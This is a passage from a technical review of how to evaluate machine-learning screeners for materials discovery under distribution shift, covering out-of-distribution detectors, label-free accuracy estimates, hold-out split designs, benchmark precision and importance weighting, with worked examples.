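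For the first check, they divided SuperCon into two clusters of similar compounds, A with 4,057 and B with 8,747. They trained a temperature model on A alone and a classifier to tell A from B. They then corrupted a growing share of the cluster labels in the test set, so that the temperature model received more B compounds marked as A. As the classifier's measured AUC fell, the temperature model's errors grew. The design nearly guarantees this result, since wrong labels directly lower the AUC and also mix in compounds unlike the model's training data. The check shows that a model trained on A does worse on B, but not how much accuracy a laboratory should expect to lose at a given AUC.

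The second check is more informative. The researchers used half of cluster A to train and test a temperature model, and used the same half as the "inside" class for ten classifiers. Each classifier had a different random set of Materials Project compounds as its "outside" class. The researchers then took the rest of A and all of B, about 10,800 compounds, and kept those whose average probability of being inside exceeded a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0 to 1, the R² and both measures of error improved, although not steadily. None of the ten classifiers had trained on cluster B, so this is reasonable evidence that a filter trained against general compounds can remove unfamiliar ones. The researchers do not recommend a threshold.

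Both checks gave the same pattern for thermoelectrics. (The reported clusters of 454 and 416 materials leave two of the 872 unaccounted for.) In both cases, all the test compounds came from the specialised database, because only those have measured outcomes. The models' accuracy on Materials Project compounds that pass the filter is still unknown.

A filter of this kind can also remove the materials a search is meant to find. Trezza and Chiavazzo cite a project in which Cerqueira and colleagues trained a model on calculated critical temperatures for about 7,000 materials and applied it to about 200,000 metals. They used the model's predictions and hand-set limits on single features to narrow the results to 1,032. Of these, 70% had a critical temperature above 5 K, compared with 10% of the training set. Trezza and Chiavazzo suggest that their own filter could raise the 70%, but they did not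 test this. Even if it did, the laboratory would need to know how many real superconductors the filter had removed, since the most original discoveries are likely to be among the compounds least like those in SuperCon.

### Is the Materials Project a fair reference?

Trezza and Chiavazzo describe the Materials Project as "less biased" than the specialised databases. The AUC can't establish this, because it would be the same if SuperCon were representative and the Materials Project were not. The Materials Project is also a selected collection. Besides the gaps already described, it generally lacks doped compounds, in which chemists have replaced a little of one element with another. Doping is common among superconductors, so a classifier could do well just by recognising doped formulas.

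The pair anticipated this objection and repeated the comparison using only the SuperCon compounds that also appear in the Materials Project. The results were similar.

This is probably their strongest evidence of selection, because every formula in that comparison is in the Materials Project, and the AUC reflects which ones superconductivity researchers chose to measure.

The second validity check shows that Materials Project compounds work as a contrast class, but not that they represent all possible materials. If a laboratory plans to screen crystals with 60 atoms in the cell, or GNoME compounds with four or five elements, it will learn little about those candidates by comparing SuperCon with the Materials Project. It can avoid this problem by using its own candidate list as the reference.

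### Flagging individual compounds

An AUC describes two whole datasets, but a laboratory also wants to know which predictions to distrust. Kumagai and colleagues addressed this by defining an applicability domain using distances to the nearest training materials. Sutton and colleagues (2020), whose method Trezza and Chiavazzo summarise, use an algorithm that searches for limits on a few interpretable features. These limits form a box in feature space and give a rule that a chemist can read directly. However, the method needs explicit features, and many current models are graph neural networks, which treat a crystal as a network of neighbouring atoms and learn their own features.

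Another approach is to train several models and distrust the predictions on which they disagree. Trezza and Chiavazzo object to relying on this general kind of uncertainty. They discuss Bayesian neural networks, which output a range of plausible predictions, and argue that the uncertainty may be as high for a rare compound inside the domain as for one outside it. They also argue that it may be too low for compounds governed by physics that the training data never covered. They did not test these arguments in an experiment.

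Out-of-distribution detectors are a third option. They score how much each input differs from the training data, often using the embedding, the list of numbers a trained network uses to represent the input. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 such detectors on graph neural networks that predict materials properties. They used four network designs, five properties and 15 ways of holding out a group of materials by composition or structure, such as halides or cubic crystals. Dropping groups that were too small left 264 combinations.

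The detectors were barely better than guessing. The best one, which measures the similarity between a compound's embedding and the closest training embedding, had a mean AUC of 0.531 for distinguishing held-out materials from familiar ones. Its AUC exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of the combinations.

To find out why, the researchers trained two classifiers on the embeddings with the true group labels, so these were in effect domain classifiers. For refractive index and shear modulus, the simpler classifier had a mean AUC of 0.60, and in some combinations its AUC was close to 1, so the embeddings contained information that the detectors had not used. For bulk modulus, perovskite formation energy and phonon frequency, its mean AUC was about 0.50, even where the chemical compositions of the two groups differed substantially. The networks had apparently discarded the difference while learning to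 predict the property. A domain classifier trained on a network's embeddings can therefore have an AUC near 0.5 even when one trained on chemical formulas easily separates the same materials, so evaluators should try both kinds of input.

MOOD also shows that unfamiliarity and error are only loosely connected. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the networks' average error was no larger on the held-out group than on familiar materials. One network predicted the refractive index of perovskites, which it had never trained on, with an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.50 on familiar materials. When a network of the same design predicted the logarithm of shear modulus, its average error rose from 0.07 on familiar materials to 0.27 on held-out halides. Detectors did better where errors grew more. Among the 153 combinations with larger errors on the held-out group, the size of the increase explained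 45% of the variation in the best detector's AUC. But calculating that increase requires labels, so a laboratory can't use it to predict whether a detector will work.

Setting aside the compounds that the detectors scored as most unusual still removed bad predictions somewhat more often than setting compounds aside at random. It closed between 14% and 37% of the gap between random and perfect choice. The benchmark did not include ensembles of models or detectors that work directly on composition, so those could do better.

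### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods also estimate the screener's accuracy on the unlabelled pool. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that no such method can work for every shift. Without assumptions about the classifier, we can determine its deployment accuracy only if the labelled data, the deployment inputs and the assumed type of shift together determine p_dep(y | x).

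A small invented case shows how much depends on the assumption. A screener selects every compound with a certain structural feature. In the test sample, half the compounds are stable, and the feature occurs in 90% of the stable ones and 30% of the unstable ones. The screener's accuracy is 80%, and 75% of its selections are stable. In the deployment pool, 36% of compounds have the feature. If this is covariate shift, the precision is still 75% and the accuracy is

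0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%.

If it is label shift, only 10% of the pool can be stable, since 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 30% = 36%. The accuracy is then

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 70% = 72%,

and the precision is 25%. The unlabelled pool is identical in both cases, so no calculation on it can tell the laboratory whether three quarters or one quarter of its selections will be stable.

Garg and colleagues propose **average thresholded confidence** (ATC), which needs a classifier that outputs a probability for each class. The evaluator gives each labelled test case a confidence score s(x), such as the highest of these probabilities, and finds the threshold t at which the share of test cases scoring below t equals the error rate. The estimated error rate in deployment is the share of deployment cases scoring below the same t. For example, if a screener is wrong on 7.5% of its test cases, the evaluator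 sets t so that 7.5% of the test cases score below it. If 20% of the deployment cases then score below t, the estimated error rate in deployment is 20%.

The method assumes that

P_dep(s(x) < t) = P_dep(h(x) ≠ y),

which means that the threshold that matches the error rate on the test sample also matches it in deployment. The low-confidence cases need not be the wrong ones, as long as there are equally many of each. Garg and colleagues proved that this holds in a simple model with one reliable feature and one that merely correlates with the outcome, when only the strength of that correlation changes. If the reliable feature's range narrows in deployment, ATC overestimates the accuracy.

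**Disagreement between two models** gives another estimate of the error rate in deployment. The evaluator trains two models on the same data with different random settings, and uses the share of deployment cases on which they disagree as the estimate. This assumes that models disagree as often as they are wrong, which depends on whether their confidence is well calibrated in deployment. If both models have learned the same mistake, they will agree on it and the estimate will be too low.

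Garg and colleagues compared the two estimates with true accuracy on images and text. The table gives each estimate's average error in percentage points. The ATC results are for the version that scores confidence by entropy (how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes) after calibration on the test data.

| Dataset and shift | ATC | Two-model disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts such as a newly collected set | 0.8 | 6.2 |
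| Amazon reviews, different reviewers | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| Living-17 images, same subtypes as in training | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| Living-17 images, subtypes absent from training | 11.4 | 23.5 |
| Nonliving-26 images, subtypes absent from training | 18.3 | 29.6 |

ATC did much better than the other method, but both did badly on subtypes absent from training. Those cases most resemble a search for new families of materials.

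A related method uses agreement among a collection of models. The evaluator plots how often each pair of models agrees on the deployment inputs against how often it agrees on the test inputs. If the points lie close to a straight line, the evaluator assumes that deployment accuracy and test accuracy follow the same line, and uses that line to estimate each model's deployment accuracy from its known test accuracy. The evaluator can't check this assumption without labels for the deployment inputs.

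*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each method ranked the models by true accuracy, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. Ranking models is easier than estimating their accuracy, since estimates that are all 20 points too high can still give a perfect ranking. On ImageNet-V2, which repeats the original ImageNet collection procedure, ATC had a correlation of 0.99 and the agreement method 1.00. The correlations were 0.30 and −0.64 on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, and 0.05 and −0.53 on a subgroup of the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert. The negative correlations mean that the agreement method tended to rank worse models above better ones.

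Confident mistakes probably caused some of these failures. In CelebA, a dataset of faces, most of the blond people in the training data are women, so models learn to use sex as a clue to hair colour and classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. On blond men, the correlation was 0.39 for ATC and 0.16 for the agreement method. The synthesizability model that learned to reject dense crystals relied on the same kind of shortcut. It might well have been confident about its errors, and a second copy trained on the same data would probably have made them too.

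*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that such methods become unreliable because all their evidence comes from the model under test, and proposes adding a separate, broadly trained model as a second source of evidence. The second model could help when it does not share the first one's shortcuts, but for unusual materials both may have learned from the same few databases.

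Even a perfect estimate of accuracy can mislead users of a screener, who care mostly about the compounds it selects. If the leading Matbench Discovery model were applied to the pool where one compound in a hundred is stable, its accuracy would be slightly higher than on WBM, about 95% instead of about 94%, but its precision would be much lower.

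## Designing hold-out tests that resemble deployment

Label-free estimates do worst on unfamiliar kinds of case. An evaluator with a labelled database can test a screener on such cases directly by hiding part of the database, training the screener on the rest and counting its mistakes on the hidden part. The hidden part should differ from the rest roughly as the deployment candidates differ from the whole database. For example, if a laboratory plans to search a family of compounds that the database lacks, the evaluator can hide a family that the database contains and count the screener's mistakes on that family.

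This kind of test measures a training procedure, because the evaluator has to train a new copy of the screener for each hidden part. The evaluator cannot run it on a finished screener from an outside supplier, because that screener may already have learned from every case in the database. To test such a screener, the evaluator needs labelled cases from outside its training data.

### What a random split measures

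Most developers split their data at random. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide it into k equal parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until every part has been the test set. The training and test cases then follow the same distribution, so the average loss estimates R(h; p_db), where p_db is the distribution of cases in the database. A laboratory that wants to fill in missing values for more materials of the same kind can use this estimate directly.

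Near-duplicates shared between the training and test sets inflate a model's score when the goal is to find new materials. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a paper about the company's own materials software, points out that scientists often measure many small variations on a few successful parent materials. Suppose a database holds 500 thermoelectric formulas, each measured at ten temperatures, and each record has a 20% chance of going into the test set. The chance that a test record's formula is missing from the training data is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million, because the formula's other nine records would all have to be in the test set too. The model can therefore score well by interpolating between temperatures, even if it has learned little about which formulas make good thermoelectrics.

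The remedy is to keep all the records for one formula on the same side of the split. *Data-Driven Materials Discovery and Synthesis using Machine Learning Methods* (2022) describes a project by Kauwe and colleagues that did this, and warns that an ordinary split would have given heavily overoptimistic results. But a laboratory that only wants to predict the properties of known compounds at new temperatures should split by record, because it will have other measurements of the same compound.

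### Leaving out a family or a cluster

Grouping by formula still leaves close relatives on both sides. Meredig and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2018, leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation, in which each fold is a group of similar materials. It imitates a search in a family that nobody has studied yet. *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (2022) explains the usual way to form the groups, an algorithm called k-means:

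1. Describe each material by a list of numbers and choose K starting centres at random.
2. Assign each material to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its group, and assign the materials again.
4. Train on all the groups but one, test on that one, and repeat for each group.

*Clustering Superconductors Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2022) reported that ordinary cross-validation had given models unrealistically high scores on superconductor data, which is highly clustered, and that none of those models had yet led to a new superconductor. *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* (2022) compared ordinary cross-validation with leaving out whole clusters, using about 16,300 materials from SuperCon and a model that sorted them into three ranges of critical temperature. With whole clusters left out, the model fitted its training data far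 better than the test data, and its accuracy varied much more from one test set to the next. Average accuracy over clusters may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy on any one family of materials.

The clusters depend on the numbers used to describe the materials and on the random starting centres, so nobody can reproduce the test unless the developers publish the groups. If one cluster holds 90% of the materials, leaving it out of training mostly measures the effect of having very little training data. To separate this effect from that of unfamiliar materials, an evaluator can remove the same number of materials at random and measure how much the error rises.

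Chemists often already know the families and don't need an algorithm to find them. In *MOTIF*, Jang, Yun and colleagues (2026) predicted the band gaps of 753 two-dimensional halide perovskites, which are layered crystals with organic spacer molecules between the layers. They sorted the spacers into six chemical families and held out each family in turn. Their baseline, which averaged the predictions of a nearest-neighbour method and boosted decision trees, had a mean error of 0.122 electronvolts.

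MOTIF itself runs a similar hold-out test inside the training data. A language model sorts the spacers by properties such as size and polarity, and the method keeps only the input features whose relation to the band gap is stable across the resulting groups. It then discards any grouping that does not reduce the error on groups left out of training. The mean error fell to 0.111 electronvolts. (Language models that predicted the band gaps themselves did much worse, with an error of 0.461 at best.)

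That mean gives each family equal weight, although the smallest has 37 compounds and the largest 232. Weighting the families by their number of compounds gives 0.119 for the baseline and 0.113 for MOTIF, so the improvement shrinks from about 9% to about 5%. MOTIF did worse than the baseline on the largest family (spacers with short carbon chains) and on the mixed group of unusual spacers. A laboratory should weight the families by how often they occur among its own candidates, and one that works only with short-chain spacers would do better with the baseline.

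### Splitting by date

If a laboratory wants to know how a model will handle the next additions to a database, it can train the model on the older entries and test it on the newer ones. Kumagai and colleagues did this with thermoelectrics. Models did badly in an earlier test of this kind, on crystal energies. In *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction*, Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) took models trained on the 2018 version of the Materials Project and tested them on compounds added by 2021.

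The models predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The best was ALIGNN, a graph neural network that led a standard leaderboard at the time. Its average error was 0.022 electronvolts per atom on a random test sample from the 2018 database. On 5,539 new entries, all made only of metals from a list of 34, its average error was 0.297, more than 13 times as large.

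| Model | Error on 2018 test sample (eV/atom) | Error on new alloys (eV/atom) |
|---|---|---|
| ALIGNN | 0.022 | 0.297 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.075 | 0.239 |
| Linear model plus random forest | 0.108 | 0.327 |
| Random forest | 0.088 | 0.382 |

A developer choosing by the random test would have picked ALIGNN over XGBoost, although XGBoost did better on the new alloys.

Most of ALIGNN's error came from one kind of alloy. The model was reasonably accurate for alloys with formation energies below 0.5 electronvolts (eV) per atom, but for many above that level its predictions were far too low, by up to 3.5 eV per atom. These were mainly three-element alloys in space group 71, a category of crystal symmetry, with strongly distorted lattices and atoms that had few neighbours. A shortage of training examples with the same symmetry does not fully explain the errors, because ALIGNN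 did well on 538 new alloys in space group 187 after training on only 15 from that group.

The laboratory could have detected the problem without labels. The researchers used UMAP, an algorithm that maps data with many features onto two dimensions and tries to keep similar cases together. The badly predicted alloys formed a cluster separate from the training alloys. The models' predictions for them also differed. In the group of alloys where predictions differed most, the average gap between ALIGNN and XGBoost was 0.69 electronvolts per atom, compared with 0.07 in the other group.

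The researchers added a few of these alloys to the training data for the random forest, which is quick to retrain. Adding 50 alloys from the island, just under 1% of the new ones, cut its error from 0.382 to 0.13. Adding 50 new alloys chosen at random cut it only to 0.27, and random choice needed about five times as many alloys to reach 0.13. Choosing the alloys on which three models disagreed most worked slightly better than choosing from the island. The gain was so large because similar alloys had caused most of the error, so it may be smaller where the errors have many causes.

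This study covers one class of material, and newer models have since overtaken those it tested. A date split is also limited because it reflects the interests of whoever extends the database. If the Materials Project spends three years adding alloys, a test on those additions gives little evidence of how well a model would find new oxides.

### Splitting by structure

Two compounds with different elements can have almost the same arrangement of atoms, so a split by chemistry may leave familiar structures in the test set. *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) describes how drug researchers deal with a similar problem by splitting molecules according to their scaffold, the two-dimensional framework of the molecule. For crystals, an evaluator can imitate a search among unfamiliar structures by clustering the crystals according to the surroundings of their atoms.

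*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) split materials datasets in six ways and tested 12 graph neural networks on them. The benchmark, MatUQ, has 1,375 tasks. The choice of split greatly affected the results. For refractive index, the networks' average error was 0.218 on materials with unusual property values and 1.572 on materials with unusual structures. For the formation energy of perovskites, average error ranged from 0.037 to 0.158 across splits.

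The team's own method clusters crystals by a detailed description of each atom's neighbourhood, and it gave the largest errors on five of the six datasets. This is partly because, for most datasets, the team chose the number of clusters that made the errors largest. For the perovskites they chose five clusters, so each test removed about a fifth of the data on average, while the older clustering method used 50. The band-gap dataset gives a fairer comparison because both methods used five clusters. The error was 0.669 with the new method and 0.486 with the old one, so the new clusters seem to be harder. But a split designed to be as hard as possible may be harder than any laboratory's actual search.

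MatUQ's results are also a reason not to choose a network by its general reputation. ALIGNN, then four years old, did best on perovskites and band gaps, while a 2025 network did best on shear modulus. Tan and colleagues report that training the networks to estimate their own uncertainty cut errors by an average of 70.6%. However, they took most of the figures for ordinary training from another group's study, so other differences between the two set-ups may explain part of the gain. The uncertainty estimates were only a rough guide to which predictions were wrong. For every dataset except refractive index, the best estimate had a rank correlation of 0.15 to 0.40 with the errors.

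### Holding out the best materials

Some searches are for a material better than any on record, such as a harder ceramic or a stronger steel. An evaluator can imitate such a search by holding out the materials with the highest values. *Known Unknowns* (Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2025) held out the top 5% for each of 12 properties of solids and trained models on most of the rest. In its plots of bulk modulus (resistance to compression) and Debye temperature (a measure related to a crystal's vibrations), the three existing models did not predict values above the highest in the training data.

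Segal and colleagues proposed predicting a new material's property value from a known material and the difference between the two. They wanted the model to learn how a change in composition changes the property, so that it could continue a trend beyond the training data.

The researchers added ordinary materials to the test set, because a test with only top materials would give the model no ordinary ones to select by mistake. They counted each wrongly selected material 19 times, to match the 95-to-5 ratio of ordinary to top materials in the full dataset. They then measured the share of selected materials that were among the very best. Random choice would score about 3%. For bulk modulus in the Materials Project, the new method scored 60% and the others 14% to 22%. It was the best or joint best on 10 of the 12 properties. Its most striking result, 67% against zero for yield strength, comes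 from a dataset of 312 steels, whose top 5% is about 16 steels.

The same results show that a model with a smaller error does not always choose better materials. On bulk modulus, ridge regression (a simple linear model) had an average error of 151 gigapascals, compared with 58 for the neural network CrabNet. Yet 22% of the materials ridge regression selected were among the very best, compared with 14% for CrabNet.

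### When the held-out group is not really new

*Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery* (Amirian, Dale and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers and found that researchers typically demonstrate generalisation on a chosen test set, such as an omitted group of materials. But an omitted group can still closely resemble the training data. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) examined this using more than 700 tasks from three databases. Each task left out a group, such as every compound containing a certain element or every crystal with a certain symmetry.

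Most of the tasks were easy. When one element was left out of the Materials Project training data, ALIGNN explained more than 95% of the variation in formation energy in 85% of the tasks, and XGBoost did so in 68%. When a space group was left out instead, ALIGNN explained more than 95% in every task. A slight distortion can put a crystal in a different space group, so the training data still contain nearly identical structures. For a missing element, the models receive properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, and can use them to interpolate between its neighbours.

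Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the main exceptions. To find out why, the researchers mapped the materials with UMAP and measured how densely the training data surrounded each test material. When they left magnesium out of training, 76% of the magnesium compounds still lay in well-covered regions. When they left out oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds lay outside such regions, and the model explained almost none of the variation among those compounds. According to Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 92% of compounds with five or more elements lay within the region covered by training data on simpler compounds. The GNoME researchers had described a model's ability to generalize from the simpler compounds to these as emergent.

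Coverage also affected whether more data helped. For compounds with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew, but for hydrogen compounds in the Open Quantum Materials Database, the error rose fivefold as the training set grew from about ten thousand hydrogen-free structures to a million. A developer who tested only on the easy groups would conclude that a larger database solves the problem.

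ALIGNN's predictions for oxygen compounds, one of the hard cases, were consistently too high, but their correlation with the true energies was 0.9, so a laboratory could still have used them to rank compounds for screening.

A weakness of the coverage measure is that it depends on a two-dimensional map and a chosen cut-off. It also matched individual errors only loosely. For ALIGNN, the map came from the network's own embeddings, and Yu and colleagues found that such embeddings can discard real differences between materials. Still, when the researchers mapped hand-made features for one XGBoost task that left out a whole row of the periodic table, 93% of the test compounds fell inside the covered region.

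An easy split may still be the right one if a laboratory's candidates also lie within the training coverage. To check, the evaluator can measure the distance from each deployment candidate to its nearest compound in the database, and from each held-out compound to its nearest compound in the remaining training data. If the distances are typically much larger for the candidates, the test is too easy. A domain classifier trained to tell the held-out compounds from the candidates gives a second check.

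### Testing on the output of a real search

The most direct approach is to generate candidates as the laboratory would, predict their outcomes, and only then compare the predictions with labels. Matbench Discovery imitates this with the WBM dataset. Riebesell and colleagues argue that when large and varied data are available, holding out clusters can produce artificial tests, and that test data should instead come from the intended search.

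The benchmark also restricts what the model receives. A DFT calculation normally starts with a rough guess at a crystal structure and "relaxes" it, moving the atoms until the energy stops falling. Models get only the unrelaxed guess, because a laboratory that had the relaxed structure would already have run the calculation it was trying to avoid. WBM contains materials from five successive rounds of element swaps, so an evaluator can also see whether errors grow as the search moves away from known materials.

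WBM predates most of the models, so testing on it simulates a prospective test. A laboratory can run a real prospective test by fixing the screener and its cut-off, then obtaining new labels for some of its candidates.

### Small errors and many false hits

Users of a stability screener decide whether to pursue a compound based on which side of the hull it falls on. Matbench Discovery builds the hull from DFT energies, as its *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* page explains, so an error in a compound's predicted energy causes an equal error in its predicted distance from the hull. An error of 0.03 electronvolts per atom does not change the classification of a compound 0.2 above the hull, but it can turn one 0.02 above into a false hit.

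Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with an average size of 0.036, the figure for the leading model in the December 2024 version of Matbench Discovery. The model will classify a compound 0.02 above the hull as stable about 33% of the time, and one 0.1 above about 1.3% of the time. Suppose it screens a pool of 3,000 unstable compounds and 1,000 stable ones that are far enough below the hull that it finds them all. If the unstable compounds are all 0.1 above the hull, there will be about 40 false hits, and 96% of the selected compounds will be stable. If they are all 0.02 above, the same average error will produce nearly 1,000 false hits, and only half of the selected compounds will be stable.

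The benchmark contains real examples of this mismatch. M3GNet had a smaller average error than ALIGNN (0.075 against 0.093), but 44% of its selections were stable, compared with 49% of ALIGNN's. Riebesell and colleagues call the region where a model's average error exceeds the distance to the hull the "triangle of peril". They also found that all the models mistook unstable compounds for stable ones more often than the reverse. They suspect this is because the Materials Project has an unusually high share of stable materials.

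Precision also depends on the length of the shortlist. The December 2024 leader had a precision of 77% across everything it selected, but about 97% among the 10,000 compounds it ranked highest. CHGNet had higher precision among its top-ranked candidates than several models that beat it on the full list. If a laboratory can run 500 calculations, it should compare models on their top 500 candidates.

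Scores have risen quickly since then. In February 2026, EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* announced that the institute's model PET-OAM-XL had taken first place. DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT leads the leaderboard that Riebesell and colleagues maintain, which has entries dated up to 31 October 2026. Its average error is 0.017 electronvolts per atom, and 93% of its selections are stable. The ranking combines stability prediction (50%) with crystal vibrations (40%) and geometry (10%), so the overall leader may not be the best at screening for stability. The leader was also trained on 6.6 million structures, compared with 146,000 for the leader of December 2024. WBM therefore probably differs less from its training data, and a laboratory whose candidates differ more from that data, or are less often stable, should expect lower precision.

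### Matching the split to the search

A laboratory whose plans fit more than one row of this table should run each of the matching tests.

| Planned use | Test | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| More measurements of compounds already in the database | Random split by record | The new conditions fall within the recorded range |
| New formulas from well-studied families | Random split by formula | Near-duplicates stay on the same side |
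| A chemical family missing from the database | Leave out one family or cluster at a time | Results for each family, and how much training data each test removes |
| Unfamiliar crystal structures | Leave out clusters of similar atomic surroundings | The held-out crystals are about as unfamiliar as the candidates |
| Future additions to the same database | Train on old entries, test on new ones | The database's new entries resemble the laboratory's candidates |
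| Materials better than any on record | Hold out the highest values | The test includes ordinary materials in realistic proportions |
| A ranked shortlist from a known source of candidates | Label new candidates from that source | Precision at the length of shortlist the laboratory can afford |
| A finished screener from an outside supplier | Labelled cases from outside its training data | Duplicates of its training cases |

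## Reweighting labelled test cases to match deployment

A hold-out test requires training a new copy of the screener for every split. An evaluator with a finished screener can instead change how much each labelled test case counts. If intermetallics are six times as common in the deployment pool as in the test sample, each tested intermetallic gets a weight of 6. The weighted average then estimates performance in deployment, provided the shift is a covariate shift and there is overlap.

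### The weighting identity

Start with the expected loss in deployment, as a sum over all inputs and outcomes (with continuous features the sums become integrals):

R(h; p_dep) = Σ ℓ(h(x), y) p_dep(y | x) p_dep(x).

The evaluator has no labels from deployment, so p_dep(y | x) is unknown. **Covariate shift** enters here, because it allows the evaluator to use p_test(y | x) instead:

R(h; p_dep) = Σ ℓ(h(x), y) p_test(y | x) p_dep(x).

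Multiplying and dividing by p_test(x) then gives

R(h; p_dep) = Σ w(x) ℓ(h(x), y) p_test(y | x) p_test(x) = E_test[ w(x) ℓ(h(x), y) ],

where w(x) = p_dep(x) / p_test(x) is the importance weight. **Overlap** enters with the division, because p_test(x) must be above zero wherever p_dep(x) is. If the pool contains crystals that could never have entered the test sample, the weighted average simply leaves them out.

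The same steps work for quantities other than the loss. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) gives the identity for any function of x and y with a finite average, so an evaluator can also use it to estimate precision and recall.

Kimura and Hino trace the method to Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who in 2000 described covariate shift and proposed weighting the training loss by this ratio. Zadrozny reached the same weights in 2004 from her selection indicator s. If the test sample came from the deployment pool and selection depended only on x, the weight is

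w(x) = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x).

Her version is convenient when evaluators know how likely each kind of case was to enter the test sample. In the invented example, each oxide was 13.5 times as likely to enter as each intermetallic, so each intermetallic needs 13.5 times the weight of an oxide.

### Two estimators

With n labelled cases, the plain estimator replaces the expectation with an average:

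R̂_plain = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) ℓ(h(x_i), y_i).

The self-normalised estimator divides by the total weight instead of n:

R̂_norm = Σ w(x_i) ℓ(h(x_i), y_i) / Σ w(x_i).

In the invented example, oxides are 90% of the test sample and 40% of the pool, so their weight is 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.444. Intermetallics are 10% and 60%, so their weight is 6. The 900 oxides then have a total weight of 400 and the 100 intermetallics a total of 600. The estimated accuracy is

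(400 × 95% + 600 × 70%) / 1,000 = 80%,

down from 92.5%. Both estimators give this figure because the weights average exactly 1.

The two estimators differ when the sample is slightly unrepresentative of the population it was drawn from. Suppose the evaluator draws 880 oxides and 120 intermetallics, and accuracy within each class is unchanged. The weights then add up to 1,111. The plain estimator gives an accuracy of 87.6% and an error rate of 23.6%, which add up to more than 100%. The self-normalised estimator gives 78.8% and 21.2%. The plain estimator is unbiased if the weights are exactly right, while the self-normalised one has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. In practice the self-normalised estimator is usually the better choice, because its average loss always lies between the smallest and largest losses in the sample and it works when the evaluator knows the weights only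 up to a constant factor.

Weighting can affect precision and recall more than accuracy. Suppose that the screener selected 180 of the 900 oxides, of which 153 were stable, and 20 of the 100 intermetallics, of which 10 were stable. It also missed 18 stable oxides and 20 stable intermetallics. (These figures are consistent with the accuracies of 95% and 70%.) On the test sample, precision is 163 / 200 = 81.5% and recall is 163 / 201 = 81%. After weighting, precision is

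(0.444 × 153 + 6 × 10) / (0.444 × 180 + 6 × 20) = 128 / 200 = 64%,

and recall is 128 / 256 = 50%. So the laboratory should expect to miss half of the stable compounds in its pool, although the test sample suggested that it would miss about a fifth.

All of these estimates assume that the screener performs equally well on tested and untested compounds of the same class, and weighting doesn't check this assumption.

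### Effective sample size

After weighting, the estimate depends mostly on the 100 intermetallics. The effective sample size measures this concentration:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal. In the example it is 1,000² / (900 × 0.444² + 100 × 6²) = 1,000,000 / 3,778, or about 265, so the 1,000 weighted cases give roughly the same precision as 265 equally weighted ones.

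The standard error of the self-normalised estimate is approximately

SE = √( Σ w_i² (ℓ_i − R̂)² ) / Σ w_i.

Weighting raises the standard error from about 0.8 percentage points to about 2.8, so a 95% interval for the accuracy runs from roughly 74% to 86%. An ordinary random sample of 265 cases, the effective sample size, would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. The weighted estimate's standard error is higher because the screener is least predictable on the heavily weighted cases. The effective sample size depends only on the weights and misses this effect, so it is a quick guide to precision but cannot replace the standard error.

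More labels help only if they are of the right kind. Testing another 8,100 oxides would leave the standard error at about 2.8 points, while testing another 100 intermetallics would reduce it to about 2.0. (How to choose new cases to label is the subject of a later section.)

Estimates for a shortlist are even less certain. The 200 selected compounds have an effective sample size of only 53, because 20 intermetallics account for 60% of the total weight, so the standard error of the estimated 64% precision is about 7 percentage points.

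These standard errors are calculated as if the weights were known. If the evaluator estimated the weights from data, they can get more accurate standard errors by repeating the whole procedure, including estimating the weights, on resampled data.

### Finding the weights

The simplest weights come from **known group shares**. The evaluator divides each group's share of the pool by its share of the test sample, as in the example. A laboratory with a complete list of candidates can count the pool shares exactly, and a chemist can check the calculation by hand. But this method assumes that, within each group, the pool and the test sample don't differ in anything else that affects the errors. Splitting the groups more finely, say by material class, number of elements and cell size, makes that assumption more believable but eventually leaves some groups with only one or two tested cases.

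When there are too many features for a table of groups, the evaluator can use the **odds from a domain classifier**. Let η(x) be the classifier's probability that a case with input x came from the deployment list. With n_test test cases and n_dep deployment cases,

w(x) = (n_test / n_dep) × η(x) / (1 − η(x)).

The first factor corrects for the sizes of the two files. Suppose the laboratory's list has 5,000 candidates, 2,000 oxides and 3,000 intermetallics. The list and the test sample together contain 3,100 intermetallics, of which 3,000 come from the list, so η is 0.968 and the odds are 30. Multiplying by 1,000 / 5,000 gives a weight of 6. For oxides the odds are 2,000 / 900 = 2.22, which gives a weight of 0.444. Without the correction, all the weights would be five times too large. The self-normalised estimator would cancel this error, but the plain one would not.

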